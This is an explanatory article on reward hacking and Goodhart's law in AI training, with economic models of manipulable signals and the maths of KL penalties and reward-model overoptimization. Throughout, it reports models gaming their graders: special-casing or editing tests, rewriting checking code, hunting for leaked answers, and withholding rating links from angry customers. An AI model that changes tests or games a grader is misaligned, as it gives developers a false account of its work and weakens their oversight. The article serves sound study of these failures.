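# Limiting how much depends on any one measurement when training and evaluating AI systems

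## What goes wrong when much depends on one measurement

Developers train an AI system by scoring what it produces and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score almost always stands in for something harder to measure. For example, developers use automatic tests to judge whether code works and users' ratings to judge whether answers are helpful. The more heavily training relies on such a score, the more the system learns to produce whatever scores well, and the weaker a high score becomes as evidence that the developers got what they wanted. One kind of remedy is a cap, which is any rule that limits how much a single measurement can change the system or affect decisions about it.

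Coding models provide a simple example. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that computes shipping costs, and four tests check it against orders with known prices. A program that only recognizes those four orders and returns their prices would pass every test but be useless for any other order. In February 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described this behavior in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After trying several general solutions that failed the tests, the model sometimes wrote code that returned the expected values directly. In some cases it edited the tests to match its own output. It often described the workaround in a comment. Anthropic traced the behavior to training that had rewarded passing tests. Automated classifiers detected it in training transcripts, but user testing missed it because it was rare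 and occurred mostly after repeated failures.

Later models have behaved the same way. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models unseen problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, first in the project's revision history, then in the version-control system's raw storage, then across the whole file system. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Cheating rates vary widely between models. Across 25 scenarios, the startup Gray Swan measured rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

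### How training uses a score

The true objective is what the designers want. They cannot measure it directly or easily, so they train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in. In the shipping example, the true objective is a function that prices every order correctly, and the proxy is the number of tests the function passes. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^*(x,y)$ for the true value of an output $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy. Training on the proxy can go wrong wherever the two rank outputs differently.

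The grader is whatever produces the score: a person, a test suite, an AI judge or a reward model. A reward model is a neural network that learns to score outputs from comparisons in which a person or another AI picked the better of two answers. Training fits the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, which is one half when the scores are equal and approaches certainty as the gap grows. Every grader misses something. A reward model reduces varied, context-dependent preferences to a single number, an AI judge passes on its own blind spots, and a test suite checks the final answer but not how the model reached it.

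The policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over all possible outputs for each prompt. The reference model is the same model before training on the proxy began, and its outputs serve as examples of ordinary behavior.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs for a prompt, the grader gives each a proxy score, and training adjusts the weights slightly to make the higher-scoring outputs more probable and the others less so. This repeats over thousands of prompts. Best-of-n draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the weights. Both methods use the proxy score to decide which outputs to favor. More rounds of training, or a larger n, increase the optimization pressure, which is the push toward high proxy scores.

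Optimizing for a proxy usually helps at first, since early in training a higher proxy score tends to go with better work. Over-optimization is the range in which the proxy score still rises while performance on the true objective falls. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose, often causes this.

To see over-optimization happen, researchers need a gold reward, a second, trusted score that stands in for the true objective and is not used in training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where the gold reward takes almost no compute. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that equals the target and uses each number exactly once. It gets two files, one with the problem and one with the checking code, and it can rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the checking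 code reports success, while the gold reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem.

Of eight off-the-shelf models that trained on this proxy, six got better at the arithmetic and two learned to cheat. The researchers then started the six over, first training them on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the checking code, but about 1.2% of those were cheats. Several models then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of problems, and its proxy reward rose while its true reward collapsed. Llama3.1-8B, with the same initial training, almost never cheated. So whether a model exploits a loophole in the proxy depends a good deal on how it already behaves when reinforcement learning begins.

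### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in 1975, when writing about monetary policy. Officials may notice that two quantities have moved together for years and try to steer one by controlling the other. Goodhart warned that such a regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His claim was about statistical relationships, and it can hold even if nobody cheats. The shorter version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities.

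In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim about social programs. The more an institution relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the work it is meant to track. Campbell's example was school achievement tests. They can be good indicators under normal teaching, but once the scores become the goal, they stop showing what pupils know, and the teaching suffers too. If corruption grows with use, a designer can reduce it by capping how much depends on the number.

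### Four ways a proxy fails under pressure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the mechanisms that go by Goodhart's name. In its basic model, someone who cares about a goal $G$ can see only a metric $M$ and accepts every option for which $M$ exceeds a threshold $c$, so raising $c$ increases the selection pressure.

*Regressional* failure comes from random error in the measurement. If $M$ equals $G$ plus a random error, the options with the highest $M$ tend to have both a high $G$ and a positive error, so their $G$ tends to be lower than their $M$. When $G$ and the error follow independent bell curves of equal width centered on zero, an option that scores 4 has an expected $G$ of 2. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. The team will be better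 than a random one but worse than its height suggested. Stricter selection still improves $G$ on average in this case. The coach can avoid overestimating the players by discounting extreme scores in advance, though this doesn't usually remove the noise.

*Extremal* failure happens when selection favors cases outside the range where anyone has checked the link between the metric and the goal. A wind gauge that works in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits. Reward models have similar limits. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimization pushes a policy toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

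*Causal* failure occurs when a metric is correlated with the goal, but changing the metric does not change the goal. Carrying an umbrella is correlated with rain, for example, but does not cause it. Similarly, a coding model that edits a failing test to make it pass increases the number of passing tests without fixing the program.

*Adversarial* failure involves another agent with its own aims. In a story from colonial India, which may be legend, British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

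Demski and Garrabrant argue that these failures tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Small trials are therefore a poor guide, since a developer who tests a proxy under light optimization may see only mildly disappointing results, then see the proxy fail abruptly when optimization increases. Adversarial failure can also happen without an outsider, because a search through a rich enough space of possible policies will find some that work against the metric.

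### Selection is enough

Training can make a model cheat more even if the model has no motive to cheat. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that a model's genuine attempts pass the tests 2% of the time, and that 1% of its outputs special-case the tests and always pass. Out of 10,000 outputs, 198 genuine solutions and 100 cheats pass. If training makes the model imitate whatever passed, the share of cheating rises from 1% to 34% in one round, and to 96% in the next. On an easy problem, where genuine attempts pass 90% of the time, the first round raises it only from 1% to 1.1%. These numbers are invented and real training moves in smaller steps, but the example fits what both Anthropic and Gui observed, that cheating is concentrated where honest success is rare.

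OpenAI's models provide a real example of this. Starting with GPT-5.1, they used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards to creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and the Nerdy personality accounted for 66.7% of those mentions but only 2.5% of responses. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, explains that the trained models' outputs were then used to train new models, creating a feedback loop that carried the habit further.

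The problem can arise without reinforcement learning too. Rogero also cites a network trained on labeled chest scans to detect pneumonia. It learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Newer language models sometimes reason openly about the grader. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Such reasoning can find shortcuts that random variation would rarely find, and a high score then reinforces them as it would any other behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it, regardless of what the model intended. One test in the paper measures whether a customer-service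 model withholds the rating link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. The paper also compares four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited its instructions more, by 32% to 170%. The increase was far larger on coding tasks, where much of the training had taken place, than on other tasks. Whether more capable models cheat more in general is unsettled, and Rogero lists benchmarks with results in both directions.

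### What "stakes" means for a model

For a teacher, the stakes of a measurement are money, a job and a reputation. A model has none of these. For a model, "stakes" can mean three things, each limited by a different cap: how far the policy may move to raise its score, how large a reward a high score can bring, and how much the score feeds back into training or selection.

| Stake | Caps that limit it |
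|---|---|
| Distance: how far the policy may move from the reference model | A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have shifted from the reference model's; quantilizers, which sample at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary behavior |
| Payout: how much a high score can earn | Clipping or saturating the reward, so that scores above some level earn little or nothing extra; combining several reward models, so that a high score from one of them earns little alone |
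| Feedback: whether, and for how long, the score affects training or selection | Held-out evaluations, which developers use neither to train the model nor to choose between versions; evaluations that developers replace over time; changing the grader during training |

A tight limit on one of these can leave the others unlimited. The proxy reward in Countdown-Code never exceeded 1, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still ended up cheating almost every time. Scores on a test suite that plays no part in training still matter if the developers release whichever version scores best, since picking the best of twenty versions is best-of-n with n equal to 20.

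Every cap on a score's influence also gives up useful information, because even a flawed score carries some. Suppose the developers of the shipping function keep a fifth order to themselves. As long as no training step or release decision depends on it, the price the program gives for that order remains fair evidence of whether the program works, but it does nothing to improve the program. Once the developers train on that order, it can become a fifth special case. Rejecting a useful but flawed score is just as easy a mistake to make. Refusing to train on the leaky proxy used by Khalifa and colleagues would have kept two models from learning to cheat, but it would also have kept six from getting better at arithmetic.

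## How much weight a gameable signal should carry

A designer who partly trusts a flawed score has to decide how much weight to give it. Economists have studied this choice for credit scores, admissions tests, search rankings and other measures that people can game. They find that the best weight is usually lower than the data seem to justify, but well above zero.

### A model of gaming

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe a designer who has to sort people or things by a quality that only shows up through a manipulable signal. Take a company that ranks websites in search results. Each site has a true relevance $\eta$, which the company can't observe. The company sees only a signal $x$, based on the site's text and metadata, and sets the site's ranking $y$ with a linear rule:

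$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma, \qquad y = \beta x + \beta_0$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight the company puts on the signal, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The site owner's gaming ability, $\gamma$, covers skill, money and willingness to manipulate, and $m$ measures how manipulable the signal is for everyone. If the weight is zero, nobody gains by gaming and $x$ equals $\eta$. As the weight rises, owners inflate their signals in proportion to their ability. Owners would behave this way if each unit of ranking were worth a fixed amount and the cost of gaming grew with the square of the distortion.

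The company wants the ranking to match true relevance, so its loss is the average of $(y-\eta)^2$. Frankel and Kartik split this loss into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{E[(\hat\eta(x)-\eta)^2]}_{\text{information loss}} + \underbrace{E[(y-\hat\eta(x))^2]}_{\text{misallocation loss}}$$

The term $\hat\eta(x)$ is the best linear estimate of relevance from the signal. Information loss is the error in that estimate. Misallocation loss is the extra error from setting the ranking to something else.

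### The loss curve

Suppose relevance and gaming ability both have mean zero and variance one, are uncorrelated, and $m=1$. The best constant $\beta_0$ is then zero, the error $y-\eta$ equals $\beta^2\gamma-(1-\beta)\eta$, and the loss is

$$L(\beta) = (1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first term is the loss from discounting real differences in relevance. The second is the loss from gaming that still affects the ranking. The second term rises so steeply because a higher $\beta$ makes owners game more and also makes each unit of gaming move the ranking further.

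| Weight $\beta$ | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the signal) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 0.59 (optimum) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (trust it fully) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A naive company would collect data before anyone had a reason to game $x$, find that $x$ matches relevance exactly, and set the weight to 1. Owners would respond, and an extra unit of $x$ would then predict only half a unit of relevance. If the company cut the weight to 0.5, owners would game less, and the weight that best fit the next round of data would be 0.8. Further rounds would give 0.61, then 0.73, and the weight would eventually settle at about 0.68, where $\beta = 1/(1+\beta^2)$. At this fixed point, the weight in use is also the one that best fits the data collected under it.

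Lowering the weight slightly below the fixed point reduces the total loss. Misallocation loss is zero at the fixed point and its curve is flat there, so a small cut adds very little misallocation loss while still reducing information loss. Lowering the weight by 0.01 reduces information loss by about 0.0064 and adds about 0.0004 in misallocation loss. Economists call this a first-order gain for a second-order loss. Lowering the weight by 0.1 reduces information loss by about 0.064 (ten times as much) but adds about 0.036 in misallocation loss (more than ninety times as much). At a weight of about 0.59, a further small cut would add as much misallocation loss as it removes in information loss.

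Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always above zero and below every positive fixed point, whatever the correlation between relevance and gaming ability. How far below depends on how much people vary in gaming ability relative to how much they truly differ. If the standard deviation of gaming ability were 3 instead of 1, trusting the signal fully would give a loss of 9, far more than ignoring it. The best weight would still be one third, with a loss of 0.56, which is less than the loss from ignoring the signal.

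In the table, moving from naive trust to the fixed point cuts the loss from 1.00 to 0.32, which is most of the possible improvement. Lowering the weight further saves another 9%. When relevance and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is always at least about 79% of the fixed point. The extra saving can be far larger when the correlation is negative, for instance if the sellers most willing to buy fake reviews also have the worst products. Frankel and Kartik construct such cases where the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the signal, while the best weight gives almost perfect accuracy.

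### Sticking to the lower weight

If a company uses the best weight, 0.59, a weight of 0.74 will keep looking better in its data, because owners who have less to gain from gaming send more honest signals. Switching to 0.74 after owners have acted would cut the loss from 0.29 to 0.26, but once they adjusted to the new weight, the loss would rise to 0.37. The company therefore has to commit to 0.59 in advance and keep to it, even though a higher weight would look better at any given time.

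Competition makes this harder. A single bank among many has little effect on how borrowers manage their credit records. If it gives those records less weight than a fit to the data would, borrowers game them about as much as before and the bank makes worse loans than its rivals. Each bank therefore moves toward the fixed point, even if all of them would lend more accurately at a lower weight. Frankel and Kartik suggest the same is true of college admissions, where more competition between colleges could make test scores less informative. They see a possible role for government intervention in such markets.

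### When a lower weight gains nothing

Gaming destroys information in this model only because some site owners game more than others. If every site owner had the same gaming ability, every signal would rise by the same amount. The company could subtract that amount through $\beta_0$, and the order of the sites would not change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that people may still waste a lot of effort on gaming then, but predictions don't get worse.

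Gaming can even help if the people who find it easiest are the ones the designer is looking for. A college, for example, might value the ability to prepare for a test as well as the knowledge a student had beforehand. With $m=1$ and no correlation, Frankel and Kartik's formula puts the best weight above the fixed point if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to measure.

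This changes when a test has a maximum score. Strong incentives can lead people of very different ability to reach the maximum, where their scores no longer distinguish them, so information is lost even if everyone games the test equally well. Test suites for code have such a maximum, and programs that special-case the tests can reach it too.

### Several signals

A designer with several signals can average graders or choose at random which measure to reward, but the simplest option is to give more weight to signals that are harder to manipulate. For credit scores, Frankel and Kartik suggest putting relatively more weight on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much of the available credit the borrower is using, if the history is harder to manipulate.

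*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) studies an intermediary that combines several features of a person into one score, which someone else uses to make a decision. The most accurate score gives some features less weight than their predictive value would suggest, to deter distortion, and gives others more, to keep the score correct on average. The decision-maker does better seeing only this score than seeing all the features. For example, a lender with all the features would be tempted to reweight them after borrowers had acted, and borrowers would expect that. Showing the lender only the score prevents this, so separating the scorer from the decision-maker partly solves the problem of committing to a weighting in advance.

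Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a different reason for weak incentives. A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test leaves out and the bonus doesn't reward. This is true even if nobody cheats and the scores accurately measure basic skills. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus should be, and in some cases the best contract is a fixed wage that ignores the scores.

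A signal can deserve little weight even if it is accurate, a possibility that Frankel and Kartik's model does not capture. Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer an alternative to weakening every incentive. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong performance pay, and the rest in another. Where that isn't possible, the employer can restrict what else workers do with their time, since removing the alternatives to a task encourages workers to do it, much as a bonus would.

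### A field experiment in Kenya

Lending apps in Kenya base their decisions partly on how applicants use their phones, and some applicants have learned to exploit this. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and then took $30,000 in a day. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) describes an app that Björkegren and colleagues built to imitate these products and tested on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid people according to its predictions of their income, intelligence and other characteristics.

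In some weeks, participants received the same payment no matter how they used their phones, which gave the researchers a record of ordinary behavior. In other weeks, the app paid them for a single behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Their response showed how easily they could change that behavior. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income.

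The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two kinds of rule. The standard rule came from LASSO, a regression method that keeps only the most useful predictors and assumes that behavior stays the same. The "strategy-robust" rule came from choosing weights that would minimize the error after people had responded:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; E\big[(y_i-\alpha-\beta'(x_i+C_i^{-1}\beta))^2\big]$$

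Here $y_i$ is the correct payment for person $i$, $x_i$ is that person's natural behavior, and $C_i$ holds the costs of changing each behavior. The term $C_i^{-1}\beta$ is the expected gaming and corresponds to $m\beta\gamma$ in the search example. For income, a person under the standard rule received 0.63 shillings for each outgoing call and lost 0.40 for each outgoing text. Texts cost far less to manipulate than calls. The robust rule reduced the weight on calls by 13% and the weight on outgoing texts by 73%. It also gave no weight to incoming texts and added a deduction of 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening.

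The researchers also randomized whether participants saw the formula. The table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error), averaged over all the characteristics the app predicted.

| Condition | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Incentive, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Incentive, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

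The robust rule was slightly worse on ordinary behavior because it discounts useful signals. When people knew the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's ($p=0.021$). Revealing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%, while revealing it and switching to the robust rule raised the error by only 9.3%. With the formula hidden, the difference between the rules was small and could have been due to chance. People who didn't know the formula often changed their behavior in directions that earned them less.

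The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. For income alone, the difference between the rules was not statistically significant ($p=0.495$). Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence to begin with. The researchers' model had also predicted that the standard rule would do much worse under transparency than it did, with an error of $7.78. According to the experiment's online appendix (2026), the app capped payments at 1,000 shillings a week, which limited what anyone could gain by gaming the formula.

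The experiment does support Frankel and Kartik's explanation of why gaming is harmful. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behavior as people at the 10th. When the researchers left the unexplained part of this variation out of their model, the model predicted the rules' errors no better than assuming that nobody games.

They also used their estimates to simulate the usual industry practice of retraining a standard rule as behavior changes. After about four rounds, the retrained rule was nearly as accurate as the robust one, but then it got worse, and for intelligence it ended up less accurate than before any retraining. Retraining can also fail to settle. In an invented example with three signals, it alternated between two bad rules. In that example, the original standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198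 once people responded to it, while the robust rule's error was 7.27 on the training data and 6.86 in use.

### How far this applies to AI training

Some of this carries over to a model in training. Here $\eta$ corresponds to the quality an output would have without optimization pressure, $\gamma$ to the extra score available from exploiting the grader, and $\beta$ to the strength of training on the score. Coding models cheat mostly on hard problems, so a passing score is the weakest evidence of success on the problems where developers most need to know whether the model succeeded. Research on these incentives has begun to include AI. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies decision rules for acting on reports from someone with a stake in the decision, and discusses the oversight of AI agents as one setting.

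Reward models raise the same commitment problem. A reward model's scores may agree closely with careful human judgments partly because it has only been used for light training, so the agreement could weaken if developers take it as a reason to train harder. Similarly, the signal in the search example appeared to deserve a weight of 0.74 only while its actual weight was 0.59.

The comparison is weaker for the effect of a lower weight. Site owners pay for gaming, so halving the reward halves the amount they do. Nothing similar discourages a model in training unless the developers add it. If training rewards only the proxy score, halving every score leaves the same output with the highest score, so the best policy under the proxy doesn't change and best-of-n picks the same output. A lower weight changes the best policy only if training also includes something that counteracts the score, such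 as a second reward or a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Models also don't respond as smoothly as the equations assume. In the Countdown-Code experiments, two models had the same initial training, but one ended up cheating almost always and the other almost never. If a model can suddenly discover an exploit, the loss curve may have a sharp jump. The argument for a small cut in weight assumes a smooth curve, and developers can't use it to work out which side of the jump they are on.

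The designer's goal also differs, because a search company only wants to sort websites that already exist, whereas training is supposed to improve the model. Frankel and Kartik note that a designer who wants people to produce higher values of $x$, as an employer might want more output, should choose a higher weight than accuracy alone would justify. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher is a closer comparison, since the score directs the teacher's effort. The comparison is still imperfect, because a teacher may teach well on a fixed wage, but a model learns nothing new without a training signal.

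The economic model fits best when companies use a public benchmark to choose between finished AI systems. The developers of those systems know how the benchmark is used, have to spend resources to game it, and probably differ in how much gaming they are willing to do. Customers correspond to the competing banks. A single customer who gives the benchmark less weight barely affects how hard developers work to inflate their scores, and may end up with a worse system.

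## Penalizing distance from the starting model

Giving a score less weight changes what a model learns only if something else in training opposes it. Usually, this is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Developers build and test a grader on outputs similar to the reference model's, so they have the most reason to trust its scores on such outputs. A policy that stays close to the reference model has fewer chances to find outputs the grader scores incorrectly, but it also has less room to improve.

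### Measuring the distance

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. For a policy $\pi$, a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The distance is zero when the two models behave identically. If the policy always gives an answer that the reference model gave 1% of the time, the distance is log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Giving up a habit adds much less distance. If the policy stops using a phrase found in half of the reference model's answers, and keeps the remaining answers in the same proportions, the distance is only log 2, or 0.7 nats.

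Training with a penalty maximizes

$$J(\pi)=E_\pi[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the proxy score and $\beta$ is the penalty per nat of distance. A higher $\beta$ gives the score less influence, unlike in the search-ranking example, where $\beta$ was the weight on the signal. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

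Nobody can add up the KL formula over every possible answer, so training programs estimate it from samples. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\Big[\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

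The program keeps a frozen copy of the reference model, runs it over each answer the policy wrote, and subtracts its log probability for each token from the policy's. If the policy gives a token probability 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, that token adds 0.7 nats. Some tokens contribute a negative amount, but the average over many answers approaches the true KL, which is never negative. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the standard setup, in which the policy receives the grader's score once, at the end of the answer, and the penalty at each token.

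### The best policy under a penalty

The objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, write $r(y)$ as $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and combine the two terms:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

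The term $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

Two outputs with the same score keep the odds they had in the reference model. As Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out, a policy at this optimum therefore inherits the reference model's mix of correct answers and wrong answers that the grader accepts. Take the hard programming problem from earlier, where 1.98% of the model's programs pass the tests honestly and 1% pass by special-casing them. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the best policies are:

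| Price $\beta$ | Honest passes | Cheats | Failures | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.0% | 1.0% | 97.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 5.1% | 2.6% | 92.3% | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 41.6% | 21.0% | 37.4% | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | 66.3% | 33.5% | 0.1% | 3.50 |

Cheats make up 34% of the passing programs at every penalty strength. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a program passes honestly or by cheating, so it can reduce cheating only by reducing honest success in the same proportion. This is still better than the earlier example, where repeated imitation raised cheating to 96%.

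The penalty does limit how wrong the grader can be on average. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the bound for the size of the grader's error, $h$, and any positive number $\lambda$:

$$E_\pi[h]\le\frac1\lambda\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big]$$

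The last term depends only on the reference model's outputs, so it stays fixed while the policy moves. If the grader's errors on those outputs are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the same inequality, with the best choice of $\lambda$, keeps the average overestimate below $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is $2s$ at 2 nats and $4s$ at 8 nats. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the last term is infinite and the inequality gives no limit. Wang, Liu and Blanchet use KL only to measure distance. Their training method guards more strongly against grader error as the distance grows, without penalizing the distance itself. It reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for a standard method with no KL penalty.

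### Penalties, budgets and early stopping

Developers can also set a hard limit $K$ on the distance from the starting model and look for the highest score within it. The best policy under this limit has the same exponential form as $\pi^*$, with $\beta$ set so that the distance equals $K$. If training uncovers an exploit that scores ten times as much as honest work, a penalized policy will move further from the starting model to reach it, because the higher score outweighs the added penalty, while a policy under a hard limit will stay within $K$ however high the score.

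Early stopping ends training either at a set distance from the starting model or when a trusted measurement starts to fall. It adds no term to the objective, but the policy at the stopping point may not be the best one for that distance, because some of the distance may come from changes unrelated to the score.

### How gold reward rises and falls with distance

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold model's score.

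They used both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the distance follows from $n$ alone. Rank the reference model's outputs by proxy score and let $u$ be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Keeping the best of $n$ draws multiplies the probability at position $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the chosen outputs gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

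if no two outputs tie. The distance grows very slowly: 1.4 nats for $n=10$, 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and 10 for $n=60{,}000$.

With $d$ for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the change in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

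If $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ for best-of-n (invented values), the gold reward peaks where $1-0.4d=0$, which is at $d=2.5$. That is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,400 samples.

| Samples $n$ | KL in nats | $d$ | Gold reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

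The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping early costs little here. A hundred samples already give 94% of the maximum gain.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $b$ term to extremal failure, which occurs on outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Normally distributed error alone would never make the gold reward fall. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

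A safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimize. The methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score. The researchers also warn that a small, well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behavior within a small KL budget.

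Gao and colleagues then tested the penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Changing the penalty's weight did not change the gold reward the policy earned at a given distance from the starting model. A heavier penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as if training had stopped early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They therefore ran all their other experiments without a penalty, though they cautioned that the result might be especially sensitive to training settings.

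If that result holds generally, choosing $\beta$ amounts to choosing a stopping point, and developers need to know where the peak is.

### How the budget should grow with data

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues saw this in their experiments but found no clean formula. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the attainable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget.

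They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool relevant. The reference model chooses among the relevant responses without knowing their rewards. The trained policy also has the $M$ comparisons. Its average gain over the reference model, $\Delta$, then satisfies

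$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

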